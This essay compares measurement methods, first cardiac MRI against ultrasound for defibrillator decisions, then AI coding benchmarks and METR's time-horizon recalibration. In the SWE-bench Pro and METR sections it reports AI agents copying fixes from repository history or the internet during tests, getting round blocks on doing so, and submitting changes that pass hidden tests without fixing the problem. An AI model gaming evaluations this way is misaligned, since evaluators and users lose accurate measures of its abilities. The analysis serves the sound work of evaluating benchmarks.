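The outcome studies mostly support this. In Caen, patients with MRI readings below 22% had about twice the risk of death, while the best ultrasound cut-off did not predict death. Champ-Rigot and colleagues also report that Rayatzadeh's group tried a 30% limit with both methods, and that it separated patients who later needed the device from those who didn't only when measured by MRI. But neither method predicted the combined outcome of death or treatment by the device in the 53 Caen patients whose disease did not come from the coronary arteries, though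 this group was small.

These studies are about predicting risk, and a patient at high risk of death won't necessarily benefit from a defibrillator. A failing heart can kill by pumping too little blood, which a defibrillator does not treat. Every patient in the Caen study had a defibrillator, so the data can't show how they would have fared without one. The studies give a reason to prefer MRI for estimating risk, but they don't support giving a defibrillator to everyone at or below 35% by MRI, and the cut-offs that worked best were well below that.

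### Keeping, converting or retesting the threshold

The simplest option is to keep the 35% threshold for every method, which is in effect what happens when a guideline doesn't specify a method. If MRI gives lower readings than ultrasound, as it did in Amsterdam, keeping the threshold will lead to more implants as hospitals buy more MRI scanners, even though nobody has decided that more people should have an implant.

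De Haan and colleagues suggest lowering the limit for MRI. The obvious conversion subtracts the bias from 35%, which gives 28.4% in their data, about 31% in Caen and 32.5% in STICH. A hospital that used radionuclide scans and had the six-point bias that Bellenger, Burgess and colleagues found would instead have to raise its limit to 41%. The trials don't help to choose among these numbers, because SCD-HeFT's 35% limit itself combined three measurement scales.

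If the readings in Amsterdam follow a bell curve, their averages and scatter imply that even with the MRI limit moved to 28.4%, the two methods would lead to different implant decisions for about 28% of the patients, the same proportion as at 35%. These patients would be split almost evenly between those who qualify only by MRI and those who qualify only by the other method, whereas at 35% most qualified only by MRI. The total number of implants would therefore stay about the same after a switch to MRI, which matters to a health service.

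The remaining option is to run new trials. Hooper, Díaz-Ordaz and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing diagnostic tests and biomarkers*, describe an efficient design in which investigators give everyone both tests and randomise only the people whose results disagree. For defibrillators, they would randomly assign patients whose reading is low only on MRI to a defibrillator or to drugs alone, and do the same for patients whose reading is low only on ultrasound. This would show directly who benefits from the device, unlike comparing outcomes among people who all have one.

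Such a trial would still be a very large undertaking. Suppose that 20% of patients whose reading is low only by MRI would die within five years, and that a defibrillator prevents 23% of those deaths. To have an 80% chance of detecting that reduction, the investigators would need about 2,150 such patients. At the Amsterdam rate of 22%, they would have to scan nearly 10,000 people by both methods to find them, about four times as many as took part in SCD-HeFT.

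The result would also reflect improvements in drug treatment since the original trials. In one recent registry, only 2.6% of patients with a precautionary defibrillator had needed it after 30 months. Champ-Rigot and colleagues note that a later trial, DANISH, found no survival benefit in patients whose heart failure did not come from coronary disease. If a new trial found no benefit in people selected by MRI, the reason might be that fewer people now need a defibrillator, rather than the change of scanner. To separate the two explanations, investigators would have to include a group with low readings on both tests, and many doctors would hesitate to leave those patients without a device.

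### Selecting patients by scar

Researchers who use MRI to choose patients for defibrillator trials have mostly looked at scar tissue instead. MRI can show scar because an injected contrast agent containing gadolinium lingers there and makes it bright on images taken some minutes later. Scar can disturb the electrical signals that coordinate the heartbeat, so it may be closer to the cause of dangerous rhythms than ejection fraction is.

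According to *Feasibility and Role of Cardiac Magnetic Resonance*, European guidelines on heart-muscle disease already advise doctors to consider a defibrillator for patients with an ejection fraction above 35% who have other risk factors, including substantial scar. The recommendation is stronger if the patient also carries a high-risk gene variant. Both recommendations have the lowest grade of evidence, and *Late gadolinium enhancement imaging and sudden cardiac death* says that such advice rests on observational data.

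The first large test of the idea, the CMR GUIDE trial, appeared in August 2026. Investigators randomly assigned either a defibrillator or a recorder that only monitors the heartbeat to 353 patients who had scar on MRI and an ejection fraction of 36% to 50%. The American College of Cardiology's *CMR GUIDE* (2026) reports that over a median of 6.3 years, the defibrillator did not significantly reduce the main outcome, a combination of sudden cardiac death and ventricular rhythms that impaired the circulation.

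BIOTRONIK's *New Evidence for ICD Decision-Making in Cardiomyopathy Patients with LVEF 36-50%* (2026) emphasises that sudden deaths, a secondary outcome, were less frequent with the device. BIOTRONIK makes defibrillators and supported the trial, but the finding is plausible. A defibrillator stops dangerous rhythms but doesn't prevent them, so counting them together with deaths could hide a benefit. The trial was also small for the question, and HCPLive (2026) reports that the investigators saw fewer events than they had planned for, partly because drugs had improved since enrolment began in 2015. A modest benefit remains possible. The result does not bear directly on the European advice for heart-muscle disease, since 72% of the patients had coronary disease.

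Evidence on whether scar predicts outcomes is mixed. In Caen, patients with both scar and an MRI ejection fraction below 22% died or were treated by the device at 2.6 times the rate of the other patients. But *Refining risk stratification for primary prevention ICD therapy*, a Dutch registry study of 252 patients with ejection fractions of 35% or less, found that neither the presence nor the amount of scar predicted either outcome.

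The Dutch have also changed their guideline for patients without coronary disease, and *Primary prevention ICD in non-ischaemic cardiomyopathy* applies the new criteria to 99 people who had already received a defibrillator. Seventy-four of them would no longer have qualified, mostly because they would have received a pacemaker that coordinates the two sides of the heart instead. The defibrillator had treated an abnormal heart rhythm in 12% of those 74, compared with 16% of the 25 who still qualified. This means that about nine of the 13 people it treated would not have had one under the new guideline. Some of those rhythms might have stopped without treatment, so the defibrillators may have saved fewer than nine lives.

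Larger trials are on the way. PROFID EHRA aims to randomise 3,595 patients with coronary disease to a defibrillator with modern drugs or to the drugs alone, which would test whether defibrillators still benefit these patients. Flinders University has registered a successor to CMR GUIDE, and ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Cardiovascular Magnetic Resonance GUIDEd Insertion of Implantable Cardiac Defibrillator in Dilated CardioMyopathy* lists a target of 954 patients with scar and no coronary disease, with ejection fractions ranging from mildly to severely reduced. Neither trial randomises patients according to whether MRI and ultrasound place them on different sides of the 35% limit.

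## Coding tests: SWE-bench Verified and its successors

For about eighteen months, SWE-bench Verified was the standard test of how well an AI model can repair software. OpenAI released it in August 2024 and stopped using it in February 2026. In its announcement, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, the company recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor, but it withdrew that recommendation later in 2026. Both are automated tests of the same design, so switching between them was more like changing the pulse sequence on an MRI scanner than replacing X-rays with MRI. Asking the people who run a software project whether they would accept the model's work is the closest equivalent to a new imaging modality.

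### How hidden tests score a change

Anyone can read the code of an open-source project and propose changes to it. On GitHub, a website that hosts many such projects, users report problems as "issues". A programmer submits a fix, called a pull request, and one of the project's maintainers decides whether to add, or "merge", it into the project. The pull request usually includes unit tests, small programs that run a piece of the code and check the result.

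Each problem in the original SWE-bench, from 2023, is an issue that programmers have already fixed in one of 12 Python projects. The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own change. It never sees the tests used to grade that change, which OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* divides into two sets. "Fail-to-pass" tests fail on the old code and pass after the original fix, so they check whether the model has solved the problem. "Pass-to-pass" tests pass both before and after the fix, so they check that the model hasn't broken anything else. The model's change has to pass every test in both sets.

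Suppose an issue reports that a function for averaging numbers crashes when the list is empty. The original programmer made the function return 0 in that case and added a test that requires 0. Another test checks that the average of 2 and 4 is still 3. A model that makes the function return "no value" for an empty list also fixes the crash, arguably more sensibly, but it fails the problem because the first test requires a 0 that the issue never mentioned.

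OpenAI knew about this weakness in 2024. To make SWE-bench Verified, it had software engineers review 1,699 problems, with three reviewing each one, and kept 500 that seemed fair.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

In the six months before the announcement, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out whether the models or the test caused the slowdown, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%).

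In 49 of the 82 problems, the tests required a detail that a correct solution didn't need. One issue requested that an existing tool for drawing diagrams of programs take account of type hints, the notes programmers add about what kind of data a function expects. The original programmer had written a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the tests load by name. The issue doesn't mention that name, so a model that solves the problem another way fails before the tests check what its code does. In another 26 problems, the tests covered things the model had not been asked to do. For one of these, the original programmer had fixed three issues in a single pull request. The problem text describes only one of them, a missing solution to an equation, but the hidden tests check all three. The other seven problems had miscellaneous faults.

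OpenAI chose these 138 problems because a strong model had trouble with them, and a faulty test is one possible cause of such trouble. The 82 are 16% of all 500 problems, which is a minimum because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. Even so, 16% is well above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had estimated. Epoch was confident partly because maintainers had merged all the original fixes, but the tests that come with a good fix can still wrongly reject other correct fixes. Epoch now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* results page.

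If all 82 problems were impossible, a perfect model would score 83.6%, and the best score was already 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered nearly impossible, so not all 82 were impossible. One of the 31 was a Django problem whose tests required a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the problem text did not clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1 or 4.2.

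This is contamination, which means that the training data contained the test questions or their answers. The problems come from public projects, and developers train models on public code. To see how common contamination was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) about every problem, using up to 15 turns to elicit what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem text, for at least some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so given only a problem's identification number, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word. Because GPT-5 had the answers and might have revealed them, OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks, then reviewed the examples it published by hand.

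The experiment shows that the models had seen some of the problems, but not how many points this added to their scores. OpenAI says models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but gives no figure. Solving the 31 nearly impossible problems would add 6.2 percentage points to a score, slightly more than the rise from 74.9% to 80.9%, though GPT-5.2 may have solved some of them by guessing correctly.

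The two faults also make each other worse. A test that requires the name `get_annotation` is unfair to a model that works out its own solution, but not to one that has memorised the original. As models fail fewer tasks through lack of ability, memorisation may account for a growing share of the difference between their scores. No fixed correction can remove this error, because its size depends on each model's training data. Cardiologists didn't have this problem, because having been scanned before doesn't improve how a heart pumps.

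### A replacement of the same kind

The company Scale AI created SWE-bench Pro. According to *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), the benchmark's public part has 731 problems in four programming languages. The problems are harder than those in SWE-bench Verified, but they come from project histories in much the same way, and hidden tests again determine the score.

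Before recommending the successor, OpenAI checked it for contamination and found fewer and milder cases than in SWE-bench Verified. No model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. But OpenAI had not yet audited the successor's tests, although a similar audit had supplied half of its case against SWE-bench Verified. It published that audit later, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after the best score on the successor had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

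An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 problems as possibly broken. OpenAI then had the flagged problems reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each problem in its original code and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken problems, or 27.4% of the 731. In the other, five software engineers judged each problem and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the problems were broken and retracted its recommendation. The true share could be higher, since nobody reviewed the 445 problems that the filter had passed.

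Others had doubted the test earlier, in a discussion on the forum LessWrong titled *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, which began the day after OpenAI recommended the test. One participant audited the full set and estimated that 15% to 24% of the problems could not be solved. This is compatible with OpenAI's higher figure, which also counts problems that are too easy to pass because their tests don't check everything the prompt asked for.

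OpenAI's figures imply that a model could still pass many of the problems classed as broken. The best model scored 80.3%, or 587 problems. The engineers counted only 482 problems as sound, so the model passed at least 105 broken ones. By the agents' count, it passed at least 56. Tests that check too little explain some of these passes, but the engineers gave that as the main fault in only 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 problems. By their count, then, at least 36 of the passes were on problems with a different main fault.

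Some models may have looked up the answers. CAIS found that an agent with command-line access could search the project's stored history for the later fix or download the repaired code from the internet. Unlike contamination, this happens during the test, and the tester can prevent it. CAIS hid the history and blocked GitHub, but warned that more capable models might find ways around these measures. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions this way.

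Much of the rise in scores was probably still real. Even if models had gone from failing every broken problem to passing all of them, that would account for 34 of the 57 points. The remaining 23 would have to come from problems the engineers had not judged broken, and the audit doesn't show how much of that gain came from skill and how much from copying.

The scaffold changed the results too. CAIS ran two of OpenAI's smaller models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano, with a plain scaffold and with OpenAI's own, Codex. Mini scored 38.3% and nano 37.4% with the plain scaffold, but nano led by 52.1% to 50.7% with Codex. The gaps between the models are small enough to be chance, but a buyer comparing the two would have seen a different model ahead with each scaffold.

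SWE-bench Pro's main weakness came from how it was built. Programmers write tests to check their own changes, usually after a discussion that the model never sees, so those tests are unreliable for grading someone else's solution. Comparing scores on the two benchmarks would not have revealed this, because both would have rejected the same kinds of correct solutions. Finding a fault that two tests share requires measuring the same work by another method. The three-way comparison of MRI, ultrasound and ventriculography had a similar limit, since it assumed that the methods made unrelated errors.

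### Asking the maintainers

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did this in March 2026. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes and decided whether to merge each one or ask for revisions. The changes covered 95 of the 500 problems and came from five models, the oldest being an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these changes, 265 had passed the hidden tests, and METR used the other 31 for a separate check.

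The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written a change. They reviewed the changes on GitHub, as they normally would, but without the automated checks that a project runs on new code. METR told them that the changes had passed tests. It also told them not to object if a change came without its own tests, which favoured the models.

Maintainers don't always agree with each other, or with their own past decisions. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 original human changes that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. A model whose changes were exactly as good as the human ones would therefore probably score about 68%, while the human changes score 100% on the test used for comparison. To make the results comparable, METR divided the maintainers' acceptance rates by 0.68. The averages below for the AI changes are calculated from the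 gaps METR reports with and without this adjustment.

| | Pass the hidden tests | Maintainers would merge | Merge rate ÷ 0.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human changes | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| AI changes, average of five models | 57.6% | 22.7% | 33.4% |

AI changes score 34.9 points lower with maintainers than on the tests before the adjustment, and 24.2 points lower after it (standard error 2.7). On the adjusted scale, maintainers would have merged AI changes for a little over half as many problems as the tests marked as solved.

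The adjustment treats maintainers' rejections of merged human work as noise and assumes they would reject equally good AI work at the same rate. That seems reasonable, but the 68% comes from only 47 changes, and METR's standard error leaves out the uncertainty in that figure. The true acceptance rate for such changes could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 29 points. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human changes, which are in their own projects' code. If that made them more lenient, the 68% is too high and the real gap is smaller than 24 points. The gap would disappear only if the true acceptance rate were as low as about 39%, far below the measured 68%.

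To check whether maintainers were rejecting changes only over minor details, METR counted a change as successful if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, a standard that about 85% of the human changes met. The models' scores were still roughly half of their test scores. Maintainers rejected some changes for style or for not following the project's conventions, but they also found changes that passed every hidden test but did not fix the reported problem or broke other code. Changes that passed the tests without properly fixing the problem were more common with Claude 3.7 Sonnet than with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even though the newer model had a much higher pass rate. The later improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality.

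It is less clear whether the gap is growing. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but the standard error was 5.5, so this could be chance. When METR included only models that were the best available when they were released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence either way.

METR cautions that its study doesn't show the models were incapable of writing code that maintainers would accept, because each model had one attempt, whereas a human programmer normally revises a change after a maintainer comments on it. METR thinks better prompting might resolve many of the complaints. It also notes that it used a single scaffold and one benchmark, that the issues were old, and that maintainers' standards may change as AI writes more of the code they see. METR disputes the assumption that a model scoring 60%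 can resolve 60% of real issues, but it doesn't advise anyone to stop using benchmarks to compare models. The newest model it tested dates from 2025, so the study doesn't justify subtracting the 24 points from current models' scores.

### How often the tests reject good work

METR counted every change that failed the hidden tests as one the maintainers would refuse. If the tests often reject good work, this assumption exaggerates the gap. To check, METR also showed maintainers the 31 failed changes, which covered 27 issues. A maintainer would have merged a failed change for only one of those issues. At first, this seems hard to reconcile with the 82 problems OpenAI found faulty.

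Part of the explanation is that the two organisations counted different things. OpenAI's engineers checked whether a test could reject a correct solution, while METR checked whether it had rejected one that was also good enough to merge. If a model writes a bad change and a bad test rejects it, the result is correct by accident.

Suppose a model passes half of the 500 problems and fails all 82 of the faulty ones. About a third of its 250 failures then involve a faulty test, so a sample of 27 failed issues should contain about nine. Suppose also that the model wrote working solutions for half of those nine. The maintainers merged about 39% of the AI changes that had passed the tests. If they were equally willing to merge these working solutions, METR should have found about two changes that the tests had wrongly rejected. It found one, which is consistent with this estimate. METR's sample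 was small and not random, and one in 27 is compatible with any rate of wrongful rejection up to about 19%.

The strength of the model matters even more. A model that passes 80% of the problems has only 100 failures, and up to 82 of them could involve a faulty test. Those 82 problems had a modest effect when models failed half the benchmark, but they could account for most of a leading model's failures in early 2026. METR could therefore reasonably treat a failed test as a real failure for models from 2024 and 2025, and OpenAI was right to stop doing so for its newest models. A method for measuring the heart doesn't usually become less reliable in this way, because patients' hearts don't all improve until they cluster at one end of the scale.

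### FrontierCode 2.0

METR's study took too much skilled labour to repeat for every new model. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has tried to build maintainers' judgement into an automated benchmark. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) described the first version in June. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task, and specified what a change would need before they would merge it.

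Some of these requirements are "blockers", faults for which a maintainer would refuse the change outright. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score is a weighted total of all the requirements it meets, including lesser ones such as readability. The grader uses ordinary hidden tests where it can and adds other checks:

- It runs the model's own tests on the old, unrepaired code, where they should fail. If they pass, they don't detect the problem.
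- It checks that the change has not touched files it had no reason to touch.
- A language model adapts the hidden tests to the names and wording that the submission uses. This could rescue a correct solution that had no function called `get_annotation`.
- A language model also reviews the code against written criteria for quality.

In one task, the model must send all of a program's warnings through a single new function. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly sent only the first line through the new function and printed the others directly. The user would see the same text, so the code would pass a behavioural test. But if somebody later redirected the warnings, only the first line would go to the new destination. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the change scored zero.

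Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on 27 October, largely keeps this method but makes the tasks bigger. Its reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines than those in version 1.1. It also puts more emphasis on thoroughness. If an issue reports a bug in one place and similar code nearby has the same bug, the model should fix both. Cognition published the scores of eight models on both versions.

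| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

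In November, Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest in the comparison it published with *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

The scores depend heavily on the number of blockers, and version 2.0 has 43% more, so they don't show that a maintainer would merge about half of a model's changes. If a task has ten blockers and a model satisfies each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, it satisfies them all 60% of the time. With 14 blockers that falls to 49%, although the model is no worse at any of them. The drops in the table also vary too much for a single correction to convert one version's scores to the other's. Publishing both sets at least lets readers see this, and METR has gone further with its own measurements by retesting old models whenever it changes its method.

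Cognition also has its own model in the table. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised a score on FrontierCode 1.1 within a point of Claude Fable 5.1. On Terminal-Bench 4, an outside benchmark, SWE-2 scored 27.3% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. It seems more likely that version 1.1 was poor at separating the best models from the rest than that Cognition had tuned SWE-2 to its own test. SWE-2 is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, and it led Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on version 1.1 and 6.2 on version 2.0, so the gains from its extra training carried over to the new tasks. Cognition also published the new version even though its own model dropped from third place to sixth on it.

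### What validates the grader

FrontierCode is still an automated test. Maintainers' judgement shaped its criteria beforehand, but software applies them, and no maintainer reviews the changes that models submit. Whether the test can stand in for a maintainer depends on how closely the two methods agree, which is the kind of question Bland and Altman addressed.

While Cognition was building the tasks for the first version, each task author tried to get a passing score with a deliberately wrong or lazy solution, then wrote a valid solution unlike the reference one to see whether the grader would accept it. Authors also wrote four solutions of different quality to check that their scores spread out properly. A Cognition researcher reviewed every task, and researchers solved a random selection themselves.

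The main evidence that this worked is a figure of 81%, which Lu and colleagues describe in two ways: as a lower rate of false positives (wrong solutions that pass) than SWE-bench Pro has, and as a reduction in all misclassifications, which would include correct solutions that fail, compared with other leading benchmarks. If an older benchmark passed 10 wrong solutions and failed 20 correct ones, removing 81% of the false positives would leave about 22 errors, while removing 81% of all errors would leave about 6. Lu and colleagues say the figure comes from an analysis of models' attempts, but they don't say who decided which attempts were actually correct.

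They also don't describe the most direct check, which would apply METR's design to the grader by showing maintainers new submissions without the scores, asking which they would merge, and counting the disagreements. Using maintainers who had not written the criteria would show how far a task reflects one person's taste. METR's 68% suggests that this could matter a good deal. Grading the changes that the projects actually merged would also help. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, Cognition's reference solution differs from the original pull request, often because reviewers had found faults in the original. The benchmark's standard may therefore be stricter than the one maintainers applied when they merged those changes. A stricter standard is reasonable, but it doesn't quite measure whether a maintainer would merge a model's work.

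Outsiders can't easily run these checks, because Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination. Epoch AI chose the label "Not enough info" for its *FrontierCode 1.1* page. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) argues that no leaderboard deserves trust without an audit trail: the results of audits, the hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Pro because its 731 problems were public, which also made it easier for models to learn or look up the answers. Cognition could publish most of this audit trail without publishing the tasks, for example by letting an outside group choose its own maintainers to grade a sample.

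## METR's time horizon: changing the instrument and measuring old models again

METR's best-known measurement is a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task that the model completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. METR introduced the measure in March 2025. In January 2026 it enlarged the set of tasks, switched to different testing software and retested 14 of its 33 models. The retest served as a bridging study because it produced paired readings, like those cardiologists collected for MRI and ultrasound.

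### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR first times people. It pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Attempts of one, two and four hours, for example, give a task length of two hours. Each model then tries every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Finally, METR fits a falling curve to the results:

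p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds on a task of length t. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β controls how steeply the curve falls. The fitting procedure finds the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely.

If h is two hours and β is 0.6, the model should pass 70% of half-hour tasks and 30% of eight-hour tasks. For an 80% chance of success, the task can be no longer than 12 minutes. A model with a two-hour horizon is therefore far from reliable on two-hour tasks.

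METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects some common misreadings. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long the model works, and models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that a model has an even chance on every task of that length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are self-contained and a program can check the answers, so they are tidier than most jobs. METR compares the human times to those of a new hire or freelancer, not of someone who already knows the project.

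The human times are rough. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempt times fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. If nobody has completed a task, METR uses an expert's estimate, and 80% of those estimates fall within a factor of four.

### New tasks and new software

For version 1.1, METR added 73 tasks to the original 170 and removed 15, for a total of 228. It also revised the wording or the human completion time of 53 tasks, leaving only 102 of the original tasks unchanged. Some of the old tasks had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or a loophole that let a model pass without doing the work. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only five of the 31.

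At the same time, METR replaced Vivaria, its own testing software, with Inspect, an open-source system from the UK AI Security Institute. METR did not rerun all 33 models because some were no longer available, some would have needed a new scaffold, and others had never been near the frontier.

Changing two things at once makes it hard to know which one moved a reading. METR dealt with this by running five models on the old tasks under both systems, and three of those on the new tasks under both systems as well. For these three there are four readings each, in minutes:

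| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

On the new tasks, the software made a difference of at most three minutes. METR concluded that most of the change in its estimates came from the tasks and chance variation between runs, and relatively little from the software.

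On the old tasks, moving from Vivaria to Inspect lowered GPT-4o's horizon by 35% and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 34%, from 122 to 164 minutes. Much of this is probably noise, but GPT-4o and o3 did score significantly higher under Vivaria, so METR accepts that these two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold. GPT-4o's total change can't be divided neatly between the new tasks and the new software, because either alone would have lowered its horizon from 9.2 minutes to about 6, and both together lowered it only to 5.

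### GPT-4 and GPT-5 on both versions

METR published old and new readings for seven models that had been at or near the frontier. These are the horizons in minutes:

| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314, from March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (1106, from November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
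| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

GPT-5's horizon is about 26 times as long as the first GPT-4's on version 1.0 (138 ÷ 5.4) and 61 times as long on version 1.1 (214 ÷ 3.5). Dividing GPT-5's version 1.1 horizon by GPT-4's version 1.0 horizon gives 40, which is not a result on either version. In doublings, the three ratios are 4.7, 5.9 and 5.3.

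The two GPT-4 models show the same problem on a smaller scale. On version 1.0, the November model's horizon was more than 50% longer than the March model's, but on version 1.1 the two horizons are nearly equal.

The estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 also fell, from 165 days to 131, which raises the yearly growth in horizons from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. The two trend lines use overlapping but not identical sets of models. METR points out that 131 days lies within the old confidence interval of 129 to 211, but that this interval describes the results an entirely new set of tasks might give. Since many of the tasks carried over, the two estimates should have been closer than the interval allows, so the fact that 131 falls inside it is only weak reassurance. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty and that the quantity it measures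 has therefore shifted a little.

Over the whole period from 2019, the doubling time stayed at 196 days. But METR had not run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new version, and the calculation uses their old readings without conversion.

Part of the large change for GPT-4 may come from the scale itself. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models, and estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans. METR assumes that difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of that time, but Nguyen and Fithian found that it hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Both GPT-4 readings are in that range, where a small change in performance can move the horizon a long way. The fall from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes could therefore reflect a very small change in how hard the suite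 was for that model.

METR also corrected its curve fitting on 3 March 2026, removing a penalty on steep curves that it had included by mistake. Most of the tasks are shorter than a strong model's horizon, so a curve that is too shallow falls to 50% success at too long a task length. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed older models' horizons less. If GPT-5's horizon fell by 10% and GPT-4's did not change, the ratio between them would fall from 61 to 55, even though the tasks, software and models' answers were the same.

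The trend seems to depend less on how the data are analysed than on which tasks are used. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human task times through to the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which might still affect the trend, but ErnestScribbler could not test for this.

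### Linking two versions of a test

METR could remeasure GPT-5 because the model was still available. When a model has gone, an analyst has to convert its old reading, and the usual way is to fit a line through the models measured on both versions. For time horizons, the natural line is on a logarithmic scale:

log(new) = a + b × log(old)

If b is 1, the new version multiplies every horizon by the same factor. That shifts all the horizons equally on the log scale, so one correction is enough for all models. If version 1.1 had raised every horizon by 20%, GPT-5's horizon would still be 26 times GPT-4's, and the doubling time would still be 165 days.

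If b is not 1, the correction depends on the model. A line through the seven pairs in the table gives a b of 1.26, and the conversion in minutes is roughly

new = 0.35 × old^1.26

The new measurement leaves horizons of about an hour unchanged, shortens shorter ones and lengthens longer ones. The London comparison found a similar relationship between ultrasound and MRI, with ultrasound giving lower values than MRI for healthy hearts and slightly higher values for severely impaired ones. A slope of 1.26 raises the ratio of GPT-5's horizon to GPT-4's from 26 to about 60. It also divides the doubling time by 1.26, reducing it from 165 days to 131.

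Such a line corrects for bias but does not remove the scatter. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 173 minutes on version 1.0 and no reading in the January table. The line predicts 230 minutes, but the seven points are scattered widely enough around it that the actual result could plausibly be anywhere from 110 to 480 minutes. For a model with an old horizon of 30 seconds, the line predicts 9 seconds, but this extrapolates far beyond the data, since no model in the table has a horizon anywhere near that short. METR may have been wise to leave its oldest readings unconverted, though its 196-day trend mixes two scales as a result.

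In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) did a similar calculation as part of an audit of the public evidence behind AI forecasts up to 12 August. For seven models, Costa found a slope of 1.206 (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390). The difference from 1.26 may be due to METR's March correction, which would tend to flatten the line. Leaving out one model at a time gave slopes from 1.126 to 1.275. A constant shift therefore looks wrong, though the interval only just excludes it.

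Seven models are too few to say much more. Costa calculates that this comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a difference from a slope of 1 only if the difference was about 25%. To detect a 10% difference with the same scatter and spread of models, an evaluator would need about 31 models measured on both versions, and METR had only 33 measured on the old one.

The slope is easiest to estimate when the models are far apart. By the same arithmetic, about 16 models would be enough if half were near the bottom of the table's range and half near the top. That design would miss any bend in the middle, and Nguyen and Fithian's results suggest there may be one. Costa recommends choosing the common models in advance so that they cover the old test's whole range and several model families.

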